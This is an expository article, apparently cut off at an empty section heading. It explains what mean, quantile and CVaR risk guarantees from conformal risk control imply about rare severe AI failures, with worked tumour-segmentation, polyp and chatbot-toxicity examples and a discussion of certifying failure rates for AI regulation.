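# What expected-loss, quantile and CVaR guarantees each imply about rare severe AI failures

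## What a risk guarantee certifies and how rare severe failures appear in the losses

A risk guarantee for an AI system is a statistical statement that some summary of how bad its outputs are will not exceed a chosen level. To obtain one, an engineer runs the finished model on a sample of cases with known answers, scores each output, and uses the scores to compute a bound for future cases of the same kind. The engineer doesn't need access to the model's inner workings or a theory of how the data arise, so the same approach works for an image classifier and for a language model that a company rents out through an API.

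Such guarantees grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s. A conformal predictor outputs a set of candidate answers, with a guarantee that limits how often the set leaves out the right one. This error is all-or-nothing, but many failures vary in severity, so *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) showed how to keep the average of a graded error below a level the user sets. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to two measures long familiar in finance, the quantile and the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). The quantile is the loss that a given share of cases stays within, and CVaR is the average loss over the worst share of cases.

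The choice between the mean, the quantile and CVaR matters most when failures are rare and severe. Navaie (2026) warns in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that excellent average performance can hide such failures. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* about systems in which one catastrophic error can outweigh everything else the operator has at stake. To see how much a guarantee protects against such an error, one has to look at the losses it summarises.

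### From the loss of one output to the loss distribution

The loss, L, measures how bad a single output is. For a model that marks tumour pixels in a medical image, *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses the fraction of true tumour pixels that the model leaves unmarked. This loss ranges from 0, if the model finds the whole tumour, to 1, if it misses the tumour altogether. The maximum possible loss is called B, so here B is 1. For a chatbot, the loss might be a toxicity rating. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings by human annotators and assigns a loss of 0 whenever the model declines to answer.

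A guarantee accounts for a severe failure only if the loss function assigns it a high loss, and loss functions miss some failures. The missed-pixel fraction, for example, does not count healthy tissue that the model marks as tumour. A model that marks every pixel would have a loss of zero on every scan but, as Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) remark in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, would give the doctor no information. Severity can also depend on context. Chen and colleagues observe that a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace conversation and acceptable in historical research. Someone therefore has to decide which losses count as severe before any statistical analysis begins. In the worked examples here, B is 1 and a loss of 1 marks a severe failure, so the severe-failure rate is the probability that one use of the system produces a loss of 1.

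*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023), which applies these methods to choosing prompts for language models, distinguishes loss from risk. Each output has a loss, while risk describes the whole population of outputs. Risk is calculated from the loss distribution, which shows how often each loss occurs.

Suppose that the tumour model processes ten scans and that the losses, in rising order, are

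0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.15, 0.70.

For any loss x, the cumulative distribution function F(x) gives the share of cases with a loss of at most x. Eight of the ten scans have a loss of 0.05 or less, so F(0.05) = 0.8. For any share p, the quantile function F⁻¹(p) gives the smallest loss x for which F(x) is at least p. Here F⁻¹(0.8) = 0.05, F⁻¹(0.9) = 0.15, and F⁻¹(1) is the worst loss in the list, 0.70.

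A system's failures are easiest to picture on a graph of the quantile function, which orders all cases from best to worst along the horizontal axis, from p = 0 to p = 1, and shows each case's loss as a height. The graph is a staircase that never descends, and the width of each step is the share of cases with that loss. A rare severe failure appears as a very narrow step at the far right, as tall as the graph allows. Frequent small errors form a wide, low step, which may well have the same area under it.

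### Three summaries as weighted averages

The mean, the quantile and CVaR are all averages of the heights on this graph, with different weights. Snell and colleagues write them in one formula:

R = ∫₀¹ ψ(p) F⁻¹(p) dp

The weighting function ψ(p) is the weight given to the case at position p. It is never negative and integrates to 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The tail level β is the share of cases set aside as ordinary, so β = 0.95 leaves the worst 5%.

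| Summary | Weight ψ(p) | Value for the ten scans, with β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (expected loss) | 1 everywhere | 0.10 |
| Quantile (value-at-risk, VaR) | all of it at p = β | 0.05 |
| CVaR | 1/(1−β) from β upwards, 0 below | 0.425 |

The mean is the area under the staircase, and the quantile is its height at a single point. CVaR is the average height to the right of β, which for the ten scans is the average of 0.15 and 0.70. All three correctly describe the same ten scans, but the largest value is more than eight times the smallest.

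If the worst scan's loss rises from 0.70 to that of a complete miss, the mean rises by 0.03, from 0.10 to 0.13. CVaR rises by 0.15, to 0.575. This is five times the increase in the mean, because at β = 0.8 each case in the tail carries a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. At β = 0.95 the weight would be 20. The quantile stays at 0.05 because it gives the worst scan zero weight.

*Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) treats a weighting function of this kind as a description of the user's aversion to risk. Equal weights suit a user for whom ten losses of 0.1 are as bad as one loss of 1. A user who cares far more about the single loss of 1 needs more weight on the right-hand end of the graph.

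In artificial examples where many cases share the same loss, the worst 5% of cases may begin in the middle of a step, with no natural way to choose which of the tied cases belong to the tail. Computing CVaR as an integral avoids this choice, because the integral includes only as much of the step's width as is needed to fill the 5%. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, a finance text, describes this as "splitting the atom" of probability at the quantile.

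### How a calibration set yields a certificate

Nobody knows the true loss distribution of a system in use. The engineer has a calibration set, a sample of n labelled cases assumed to come from the same source as future ones. In most of these methods, the engineer also has a setting λ to adjust. The tumour model in *Conformal Risk Control* marks every pixel whose estimated tumour probability is at least 1−λ, so a larger λ means it marks more pixels and misses fewer tumour pixels. In a chatbot, λ can be a cut-off on an automatic toxicity score, with the system discarding any draft that scores above it. λ can also be a choice from a list. Zollo and colleagues describe an organisation choosing among 25 combinations of five system prompts and five sample exchanges.

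For each candidate setting, the engineer computes the losses on the calibration set, derives from them an upper bound on the chosen summary, and keeps the setting if the bound is no higher than the certified level α. Among the settings that survive, the engineer can take the most useful. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, define what the chosen setting λ̂ must then satisfy:

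P( R(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

R(λ̂) is the system's true risk at that setting, measured as the mean, quantile or CVaR over the whole population. The level α is the highest risk the user will tolerate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) uses α = 0.1 for the mean in the tumour case, so that the model misses, on average, no more than a tenth of the tumour pixels. The confidence parameter δ is the allowed probability that the certificate is false because of an unlucky calibration sample, such as one made up of unusually easy cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative value for δ, while Snell's and Zollo's groups use 5%.

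For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true mean is no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) above the mean of a sample of n losses. With 1,000 calibration scans and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.039. To certify a mean loss of at most 0.10 at one setting fixed in advance, the engineer needs a calibration mean of about 0.061 or lower. Sharper inequalities shrink the margin. If the engineer searches through many settings, one of them may pass by luck, and *Learn then Test* handles this as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once.

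The calculation uses the ceiling B because the next case's loss is unknown. The *Conformal Risk Control* method, whose guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and has no separate δ, treats that loss as if it were B, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) explains. The method therefore needs a minimum number of calibration cases, even if all their losses are zero. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives this minimum as B/α − 1, which is 49 for B = 1 and α = 0.02.

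β and δ are easy to confuse because both are often given as 95% or 5%. The organisation in Zollo's example wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's outputs (β = 0.925) have a toxicity below 0.05 (α). The 92.5% is the minimum share of outputs below that toxicity level if the certificate is true, while the 95% describes how reliable the procedure that produced the certificate is. Raising the confidence to 99% would make a false certificate less likely, but the certificate would still not limit the toxicity of the remaining 7.5% of outputs.

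### Four loss patterns and three certificates

Real loss distributions are irregular. Chen and colleagues note that most chatbot outputs are harmless and the harmful ones appear only in the tail. Guarantees are easier to judge on simple distributions where every quantity can be calculated by hand, so this section uses four, each with B = 1.

| Pattern | Losses | Quantile function | Mean | Severe-failure rate |
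|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 on every case | 0.02 throughout | 0.02 | 0 |
| B | 1 in 2% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0 up to p = 0.98, then 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| C | 0.2 in 10% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0 up to p = 0.90, then 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| D | 1 in 0.1% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0 up to p = 0.999, then 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

A tumour model with pattern A misses 2% of the tumour pixels on every scan, perhaps a thin rim that a radiologist would easily fill in. With pattern C, it is perfect on nine scans out of ten and misses a fifth of the tumour on the tenth. With pattern B, it is perfect on 98 scans out of 100 and misses the tumour completely on the other two.

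Yet A, B and C all have the same mean loss of 0.02, which is the area under each staircase. A's staircase is a single step of width 1 and height 0.02. The only step above zero has width 0.02 and height 1 for B, and width 0.10 and height 0.2 for C. Only B contains severe failures, so the mean alone can't show whether severe failures are present.

Pattern D has a mean of 0.001, a twentieth of A's. Ranking the four systems by average loss therefore puts D first, although D sometimes fails completely and A never does. D is also the pattern closest to the worry that motivates much AI safety work. Navaie writes that most AI fields might regard a 99.9% success rate as excellent, but that in alignment research, which tries to keep highly capable systems acting acceptably even in the worst case, the remaining 0.1% could hide an existential catastrophe. He compares this with commercial aviation, where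 the design target for catastrophic failures is below one in a billion per flight-hour. He offers that figure only as an analogy, because alignment lacks the base rates and well-defined failure modes needed to make such a number meaningful.

In a sample of 1,000 calibration cases, B would have about 20 losses of 1, so reading through the individual losses instead of a summary would reveal its pattern. For D, the expected number is one, and the chance of seeing none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 200 cases, the number that Shi and colleagues use in their experiments, that chance rises to about 82%, so D would usually look like a system that never errs. The events that define the tail appear least often in the data, which Chen and colleagues identify as the basic difficulty of controlling tail risk.

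Three certificates serve as test pieces for the patterns, with β = 0.95 wherever a tail level applies:

- the mean loss is at most 0.02;
- the 95% quantile is at most 0.05, or in other words at least 95% of cases have a loss of 0.05 or less;
- the 95% CVaR is at most 0.05, so the worst 5% of cases have an average loss of 0.05 or less.

The quantile and CVaR certificates both use the number 0.05, but the CVaR certificate is stricter. The average of the worst 5% of losses is at least as high as the loss at which that 5% begins, so any system that meets the CVaR certificate also meets the quantile certificate, but not vice versa.

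A true certificate establishes only that the system's loss distribution is one of those whose summary is at or below α. The first certificate, for instance, is true of all four patterns, so a user who holds only that certificate could be dealing with A or with B. Other evidence, such as a record of past incidents or an understanding of how the model fails, may narrow the possibilities, but then the reassurance comes from that evidence. A guarantee by itself supports no more confidence than the worst distribution that satisfies it would justify. We therefore assume that each certificate is true and ask which loss distributions satisfy it, and which of these has the highest rate of severe failures.

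## Reading an expected-loss guarantee: how many severe failures fit under a certified mean

Expected-loss guarantees are now used in medical imaging. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) lists methods that limit the share of a lesion a model misses in a 3D scan, or the share of false discoveries among the structures it marks. The number of severe failures a certified mean allows depends partly on how the engineer obtains it, because the usual method aims for a mean close to the certified level.

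### How conformal risk control sets the mean

Conformal risk control, the method from the tumour example, needs a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises. For each candidate λ, the engineer averages the losses of the n calibration cases to get R̂(λ), corrects this average for the unknown next case, and checks whether

n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

She keeps the smallest λ that passes, called λ̂, or the most cautious setting if none passes. The left-hand side is the average of n+1 losses, the n she observed plus one extra loss that she sets to the ceiling B.

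With 1,000 scans, B = 1 and α = 0.1, conformal risk control allows the calibration losses to add up to at most 99.1, a mean of 0.0991. This is well above the limit of 0.061 from Hoeffding's inequality because conformal risk control's guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets. A particular set can lead to a setting whose true mean is somewhat higher than α.

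Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the guarantee by supposing that the engineer could also see the losses of the next case. She could then find λ′, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n+1 cases is at most α. λ′ depends only on the collection of cases, not on which one is new. Since the cases come from the same source in no particular order, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore their average loss, which is at most α.

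In reality she can't compute λ′, because she doesn't know the new case's loss. But that loss is never more than B, so any setting that passes with B in its place would also pass with the true value. Hence λ̂ is at least as cautious as λ′. The last step uses monotonicity, the requirement that no case's loss ever rises as λ rises. Moving from λ′ to the more cautious λ̂ can then only lower the expected loss, which therefore stays at or below α. (The theorem also assumes that the most cautious setting keeps every loss at or below α, along with a technical continuity condition.)

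Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the cases are independent and the losses have no jumps at predictable settings, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1), or about 0.098 in the example. An engineer who asks for a mean of at most 0.1 will therefore get a system whose mean is very close to 0.1, because the procedure stops at the least cautious setting that passes.

The missed-pixel fraction is monotone because a larger λ marks more pixels, but many other losses are not. In medical screening with several diagnostic criteria, for example, a wider decision rule may prevent some errors and cause others (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*). Without monotonicity, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the engineer chose. The counterexample has many equally bad settings, with calibration losses that vary independently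 across settings. With enough settings, one will have a low calibration mean by luck, and the procedure will pick it.

Two extensions from 2026 cover non-monotone losses. Aldirawi and colleagues show that with m candidate settings, the expected loss exceeds α by at most a term of order √(log m / n). For 100 settings and B = 1, this term is about 0.056 with 1,000 calibration cases and 0.018 with 10,000, and the engineer can subtract it from α in advance. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead measures how stable the choice of setting is when one case is removed from the data, and lowers the target accordingly. Monotone losses need no such reduction. Both extensions still certify a mean, so they allow as many severe failures as the guarantee for monotone losses does.

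### From the mean to the rate of severe failures

Let t be the loss at which a failure counts as severe. Every case with a loss of t or more contributes at least t to the average, and the remaining cases contribute at least zero, provided that losses are never negative. The mean is therefore at least t · P(L ≥ t). If the mean is at most α, it follows that

P(L ≥ t) ≤ α/t

Markov's inequality gives P(L ≥ t) ≤ α/t. On the graph of the quantile function, a rectangle of height t and width P(L ≥ t) fits under the right-hand end of the curve. The area under the whole curve is the expected loss, which is at most α, so the rectangle can be no wider than α/t.

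No smaller bound follows from the mean alone. A system whose loss is t in a share α/t of cases and 0 in all others has a mean loss of exactly α, so it satisfies the certificate, and its rate of severe failures is α/t. The table gives the highest rate for three certified levels.

| Loss that counts as severe | α = 0.1 | α = 0.02 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or more | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 or more | 20% | 4% | 0.2% |
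| 1 | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |

Pattern C from the previous section reaches the limit in the first row, and patterns B and D reach the limit in the last. With α = 0.1 and B = 1, one case in ten may fail completely.

The figures in a column are alternatives. A system that fails completely in 10% of cases uses up the whole allowance of 0.1, so it must have zero loss on the other 90%. Knowing that some loss occurs in every case therefore tightens the bound. If the tumour model is known to miss at least a share m of the pixels on every scan, less of the allowance remains for severe failures, and their rate is at most (α − m)/(t − m). With m = 0.04, α = 0.1 and t = 1, the limit falls from 10% to 6.25%.

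By the same arithmetic, upgrading a model can worsen its results on hard scans without changing the certified bound. Suppose a new version does better on easy scans and the engineer recalibrates it to the same α. The mean calibration loss is now lower, so a less cautious λ may pass, and at that setting the new version can do worse on hard scans than the old one did.

### The tumour certificate and the polyp experiment

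A model that misses a tenth of every tumour satisfies the tumour certificate at α = 0.1. So does a model that outlines nine out of ten tumours perfectly and misses the tenth entirely. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, the first model leaves every outline slightly incomplete, while the second leaves about 100 patients with no part of their tumour marked. A radiologist might have no reason to recheck a scan on which the model marked nothing.

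In 2022, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on images of polyps, growths in the gut that can turn into cancer. They pooled five public datasets, calibrated an existing segmentation network called PraNet on 1,000 images at α = 0.1, and measured the missed fraction on the remaining 781. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the mean risk was 0.0987 with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The mean is within the theoretical range of 0.098 to 0.1. If the results were roughly normally distributed, nearly half of the splits had a validation average above 0.1, which a marginal guarantee permits.

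The standard deviation of 0.0114 measures how much the average loss over 781 validation images changed from split to split. The paper does not report how much the loss varied between images or how many polyps the model missed entirely, but we can roughly estimate the variation between images. If the losses of single images have standard deviation s, the difference between the calibration and validation averages has a standard deviation of about s·√(1/1000 + 1/781), or 0.048s. The calibration average is held close to 0.099, so nearly all of the observed 0.0114 must come from this difference, which makes s about 0.24.

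A loss between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.1 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.3. The model that misses one tumour in ten entirely has this maximum standard deviation, while the model that misses a tenth of every tumour has a standard deviation of zero. An estimate of 0.24 for the polyp losses suggests that they were much closer to the first pattern.

Newer work by Luo and Zhou (2025), *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, supports this. They ran standard conformal risk control with PraNet on a similar collection of 798 polyp images, using 70% for calibration and 30% for testing, and repeated the split 100 times. At α = 0.1 the model found 90.0% of the polyp pixels on average, with an unlabeled 0.251 in brackets in their table. The bracketed figures are consistent with standard deviations across images. The mean distance from the 90% target is 0.157, with 0.196 in brackets, and 0.157²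 + 0.196² comes to 0.251², as it should if both bracketed figures are standard deviations over single images.

On that reading, one can work out a minimum for the number of bad failures. A mean loss of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.251 give a mean squared loss of about 0.073. When a loss is below one half, its square is at most half the loss, and otherwise its square is at most the loss itself. Together these give

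P(L ≥ 0.5) ≥ (0.073 − 0.5 × 0.1)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.046

The model missed at least half of the polyp in at least 4.6% of the test images and, by Markov's inequality, in at most 20%. These figures don't determine how many polyps it missed completely. Luo and Zhou write that some images have very high false-negative rates while others have negligible ones.

The best variant of their proposed remedy ranks the pixels within each image, corrects the network's probabilities, and sets a separate threshold for each group of images with a similar amount of predicted polyp. At the same α, it found 90.8% of polyp pixels on average and lowered the bracketed figure from 0.251 to 0.158. The losses became much more even, but a reader who saw only the two certificates could not tell the systems apart.

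Uneven losses may also fall on a recognisable group. Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, used a different network on polyp images and found an overall mean loss of 0.083 under standard conformal risk control at α = 0.1, but a mean of 0.249 in the worst of three groups sorted by polyp size. (That is the figure in their table; their text gives 0.319.)

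### How the loss scale decides what the mean allows

The bound α/t depends on the score that someone chose to give a severe failure. Suppose a developer assigns a loss of 0 to harmless answers, 0.8 to rude answers and 1 to dangerous instructions. A chatbot that gives rude answers in 12% of conversations then has a mean loss of 0.096, and so does one that gives dangerous instructions in 9.6% of conversations. A procedure that uses only the mean will rate these two chatbots as equally good, although hardly any user or regulator would.

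Now suppose that the developer lowers the score of a rude answer to 0.01. At α = 0.1, the certificate still permits dangerous instructions in 10% of conversations, but the new scale lets the developer choose a much smaller α. Rude answers in 12% of conversations now add only 0.0012 to the mean, so the developer could aim for α = 0.005, which limits dangerous instructions to 0.5%. On the old scale, α = 0.005 would have required a rate of rude answers below 0.63%, which may be out of reach. If the scale scores severe harm only slightly above mild harm, the developer has to choose α large enough for the mild harm, and severe failures could then make up the same loss without violating the guarantee.

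Scoring a severe failure well below the ceiling would be even worse, because the guarantee would then allow more such failures. At α = 0.1, a severe failure with a score of 0.2 could occur in half of all cases. Multiplying every loss by the same number does not change the allowed rate, because α and B change in proportion.

Lowering α makes the model less useful, because to miss fewer polyp pixels it has to mark more pixels, including healthy ones. Better training can partly offset this. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) fine-tunes PraNet with the calibration step built into the training and reports false-positive rates 23–42% lower on average than its comparison methods, with the same guarantee on missed pixels.

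How the loss counts harm also matters. The missed-pixel fraction gives every scan equal weight, so missing a tiny tumour completely adds as much to the mean loss as missing a huge one. If the engineer had pooled the pixels of all scans instead, the small tumours would barely affect the average. Suppose 90 scans each contain a tumour of 5,000 pixels and 10 scans each contain one of 50 pixels. A model that completely missed only the small tumours would have a mean loss of 0.1 per scan, but a pooled loss of about 0.001.

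Conformal risk control needs a finite ceiling B on the loss, so an engineer who measures harm in money has to cap it even when harm has no natural maximum. The certified mean then leaves out any harm above the cap. Suppose the cap is $1 million and the certified mean is $1,000 per use, so at most one use in a thousand can reach the cap. If exactly one in a thousand does and the rest cause no harm, the capped mean is $1,000 whether each failure costs $1 million or $1 billion, but in the second case the true mean is $1 million per use.

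Such a cap is hard to set for AI systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, argues that the worst incidents appear to be getting more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. A cap based on the worst incident so far could be too low within a few years. The paper also describes a catastrophe in which about $100 billion of direct damage leads to several trillion dollars of lost economic output, so the right cap depends on whose losses the certificate is meant to cover.

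Raising the cap makes the certificate harder to obtain, because the correction B/(n+1) grows with it. With a cap of $1 billion and α still at $1,000, the engineer would need at least 999,999 calibration cases even if none of them caused any harm. The polyp study by Combes and colleagues shows the effect on a smaller scale. It gave very large polyps, which made up 5% of the images, 65% of the weight in the average. This multiplies the losses on those images by 13 and raises B to about 13. With 400 calibration images, the correction then takes up about 0.032 of the allowed 0.1, compared with 0.0025 without weights. The weighted method became so conservative that the ordinary mean loss fell to 0.033. The weighting was still partly successful, since it reduced the loss in the worst size group from 0.249 to 0.117.

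### Certifying the rate of the severe event itself

A defender of expected-loss guarantees can reply that the problem is the choice of loss, and suggest an indicator loss that equals 1 when a severe failure happens and 0 otherwise. The mean of this loss is the probability of a severe failure, so a certified mean of 0.02 limits the severe-failure rate to 2%. Small errors don't count toward that limit, and no one has to decide how many rude answers equal one dangerous one.

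Conformal risk control can bound the rate of severe failures directly if the loss is 1 for a severe failure and 0 otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that ordinary conformal prediction is conformal risk control with this kind of indicator loss, where the event is that the set of answers leaves out the right one. For the tumour model, let the severe event be that the model misses more than half of the tumour. The missed fraction can only fall as λ rises, so the indicator can change from 1 to 0 but never back, which satisfies the monotonicity requirement. With 1,000 scans and α = 0.02, the engineer needs a setting at which at most 19 of the scans are severe failures. A certificate on the average missed fraction at α = 0.1 would have allowed a severe-failure rate of up to 20%.

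Mossina and Friedrich (2025) apply this approach to the opposite error in *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*. They shrink the marked area until, with high probability, the proportion of false positives in an image stays below a tolerance the user chooses. Their guarantee therefore limits how often an image exceeds the tolerance, whereas conformal risk control with a graded loss would limit the average proportion.

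For a known type of severe failure, an indicator loss seems better than a graded one, but it requires a sharp definition of severe. If severe means missing more than half of the tumour, a scan on which the model misses 49% counts as a success, and one on which it misses 51% counts the same as a complete miss. Severity is harder to define for a chatbot because it depends on context. A type of failure that nobody thought to include in the definition has an indicator loss of zero, however often it occurs.

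Reviewers also have to recognise severe failures in the calibration data. Suppose they notice only 80% of them. A certificate at 2% then limits the rate of failures they would notice, and the true rate can be as high as 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%. This correction is modest if the 80% figure is reliable. For failures that are hard to detect, such as subtly wrong medical advice, the share that reviewers notice may be unknown, which makes the correction unknown too.

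An indicator loss also records only whether a failure crosses the severity threshold. A failure above the threshold that hurts one person counts the same as one that hurts thousands, as it does under a capped loss, and harm below the threshold counts as zero. Pattern C, which misses a fifth of the tumour on every tenth scan, has no severe failures and passes at every α. No hospital would want a model that misses 49% of every tumour, but it would also get a perfect score and pass.

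An engineer can address this by certifying both the mean loss and the rate of severe failures. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that she can control several risks at once by finding the required λ for each and using the most cautious one. For the tumour model, she could require a mean missed fraction of at most 0.1 and also require that the model miss more than half the tumour on at most 2% of scans. These limits rule out both the model that misses every tenth tumour whole, which exceeds the 2% limit, and the one that misses 49% of every tumour, which exceeds the limit on the mean. They still allow complete misses on 2% of scans. Excluding those would require a smaller α for the indicator loss, which needs more data.

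### A proposal to certify failure probabilities under AI regulation

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose basing AI regulation on a certified failure rate. They observe that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require evidence that high-risk systems are safe, but don't define acceptable risk as a number. Under their proposal, a public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to, such as street images with a certain amount of glare. The developer would then have to show by statistical testing that the system's failure rate on those inputs is no higher. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor could repeat it.

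The proposal has an advantage over a certified mean on a graded loss because the authority must say publicly what counts as a failure and how often society will accept one. A developer who designs a loss scale can settle both questions without anyone noticing. Levy and Perl compare the authority's decision to setting a speed limit, which also implies a tolerated number of accidents.

The statistical part is less convincing for very rare failures. It relies on RoMA, which randomly perturbs an input and records the highest confidence the model gives any wrong answer. RoMA then fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and uses it to estimate the probability that a wrong answer's confidence crosses a chosen threshold. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. These estimates depend heavily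 on the normal fit, whereas conformal risk control makes no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution.

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians, and take their target from aviation, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. On a normal curve, that probability lies about six standard deviations from the mean, beyond almost any value a test would produce, so checking that the observed values look normal reveals little about the curve there. The evidence for RoMA's accuracy doesn't cover probabilities that small either. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks its estimates came within 1% of the exact probabilities, and in a test of language models with typing errors it estimated 94.44% where the true value was 94.61%. Errors of that size would matter little for a target of 5%, but they are far larger than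 one in a billion. Shrinking the Hoeffding margin to 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ sampled images.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality test often fails for language models given text with typing errors, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system. They present the braking example as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range.

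Another difficulty is that gRoMA tests only images that the model classifies correctly before any disturbance. It therefore leaves out pedestrians whom the system fails to recognise in a clear image, although the authority surely had such failures in mind. The test also measures a probability per disturbed image, whereas the target is per hour of driving, and a camera takes many images in an hour. Levy and Perl weight each type of disturbance by how often it occurs on the road, but those weights would also have to convert images into hours. The certified event is a misclassification, so the test does not count cases where the car recognises the pedestrian but brakes too late.

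## Reading a quantile guarantee: what is left unconstrained beyond the quantile

A quantile guarantee limits how often the loss exceeds α. Limiting the rate of a stated event, as Levy and Perl propose for regulators, therefore doesn't need a separate kind of certificate. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, the loss may exceed 0.05 in up to 5% of cases, and the guarantee doesn't limit how large the loss is in those cases.

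### The quantile as a limit on a rate

Since F⁻¹(β) is the smallest loss x for which F(x) ≥ β, it is at most α whenever F(α) ≥ β. Conversely, if F⁻¹(β) is at most α, then F(α) ≥ β, because F never falls as x rises. Since P(L > α) = 1 − F(α), it follows that

F⁻¹(β) ≤ α exactly when P(L > α) ≤ 1 − β

The probability on the right is the mean of the indicator loss for the event L > α. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this to extend conformal risk control to quantiles. Let k(λ) be the number of calibration cases whose loss exceeds α at setting λ. The engineer keeps the smallest λ for which

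(k(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 1 − β

The extra 1 replaces the ceiling B in the formula for the mean, because an indicator loss is at most 1. As before, the guarantee is marginal and requires losses that never rise with λ.

With 1,000 scans and β = 0.95, the loss may exceed α on at most 49 of them. To find the setting, the engineer can record the smallest λ at which the model misses no more than 5% of the tumour in each scan, then sort these values. The 951st is λ̂, since only 49 scans would need a more cautious setting. This is ordinary conformal prediction, with the required λ as each scan's score. If the scores vary continuously, so that there are no ties, the loss exceeds α with a probability of at least 1 − β − 1/(n+1), or about 4.9%, so the engineer should expect this to happen in about one case in twenty.

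The indicator certificates in the previous section were also quantile guarantees. If the model misses more than half of the tumour on at most 2% of scans, the 98% quantile of the missed fraction is at most 0.5. This certificate directly limits how often severe failures happen, because α = 0.5 is the point where a failure becomes severe and 1−β = 2% is the rate the hospital will tolerate. A certificate with a small α and β = 0.95 describes ordinary cases instead.

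### The worst distribution under a quantile guarantee

In the worst distribution that satisfies the guarantee, a share β of cases have a loss of α, and the remaining 1−β all have the maximum loss B. The mean loss is then βα + (1−β)B, and the CVaR, which is the average over those remaining cases, is B. For example, if β = 0.95, α = 0.05 and B = 1, one case in twenty is a severe failure, the mean loss is 0.0975 and the CVaR is 1.

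For any severity threshold t above α, the rate of severe failures can be as high as 1−β. This limit does not fall as t rises, unlike the limit of α/t under a certified mean. The table compares the highest possible rates for two of the test certificates.

| Loss that counts as severe | Mean at most 0.02 | 95% quantile at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 20% | 5% |
| 0.2 or more | 10% | 5% |
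| 0.4 or more | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 2% | 5% |

The quantile certificate is stricter for failures with a loss between 0.05 and 0.4, and the mean certificate is stricter for worse failures. Lowering the quantile's α from 0.05 to 0.001 improves the ordinary cases but leaves every figure in the last column at 5%.

The four patterns from the first section show the same weakness. Patterns B and D miss the whole tumour on 2% and 0.1% of scans respectively, but both have a 95% quantile of 0 and pass. Pattern C has no severe failures, but it misses a fifth of the tumour on 10% of scans, so its 95% quantile is 0.2 and it fails. Pattern A passes with a quantile of 0.02, but it would rank behind B and D by quantile.

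The quantile can also hide an increase in severe failures. If B's rate of complete misses rose from 2% to 5%, its 95% quantile would stay at 0, the best possible value, and an operator who tracked only the quantile would not see the change. At a rate of 5.1%, the quantile would jump to 1, the worst possible value.

Chen and colleagues object that quantiles often underestimate tail risk because they leave out the more extreme quantiles. Their experiment with quantile control gives an idea of how much of its allowance a tuned system can use. They generated 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts with the language model LLaMA 2 7B and used a toxicity classifier in place of human raters. The loss for a prompt was the toxicity of the worst response that passed a cut-off on a second, less accurate toxicity score. They chose the cut-off to hold the 50%, 75% or 90% quantile of this loss below targets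 from 0.15 to 0.35.

With the least conservative of their three methods, the quantile on held-out prompts was extremely close to the target. At β = 0.9, the worst accepted response was therefore more toxic than the target for roughly one prompt in ten. A quantile guarantee doesn't limit how toxic these responses can be, and some may have been much more toxic than the target because the scores of the original responses had a long tail.

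### Choosing a setting under a quantile limit

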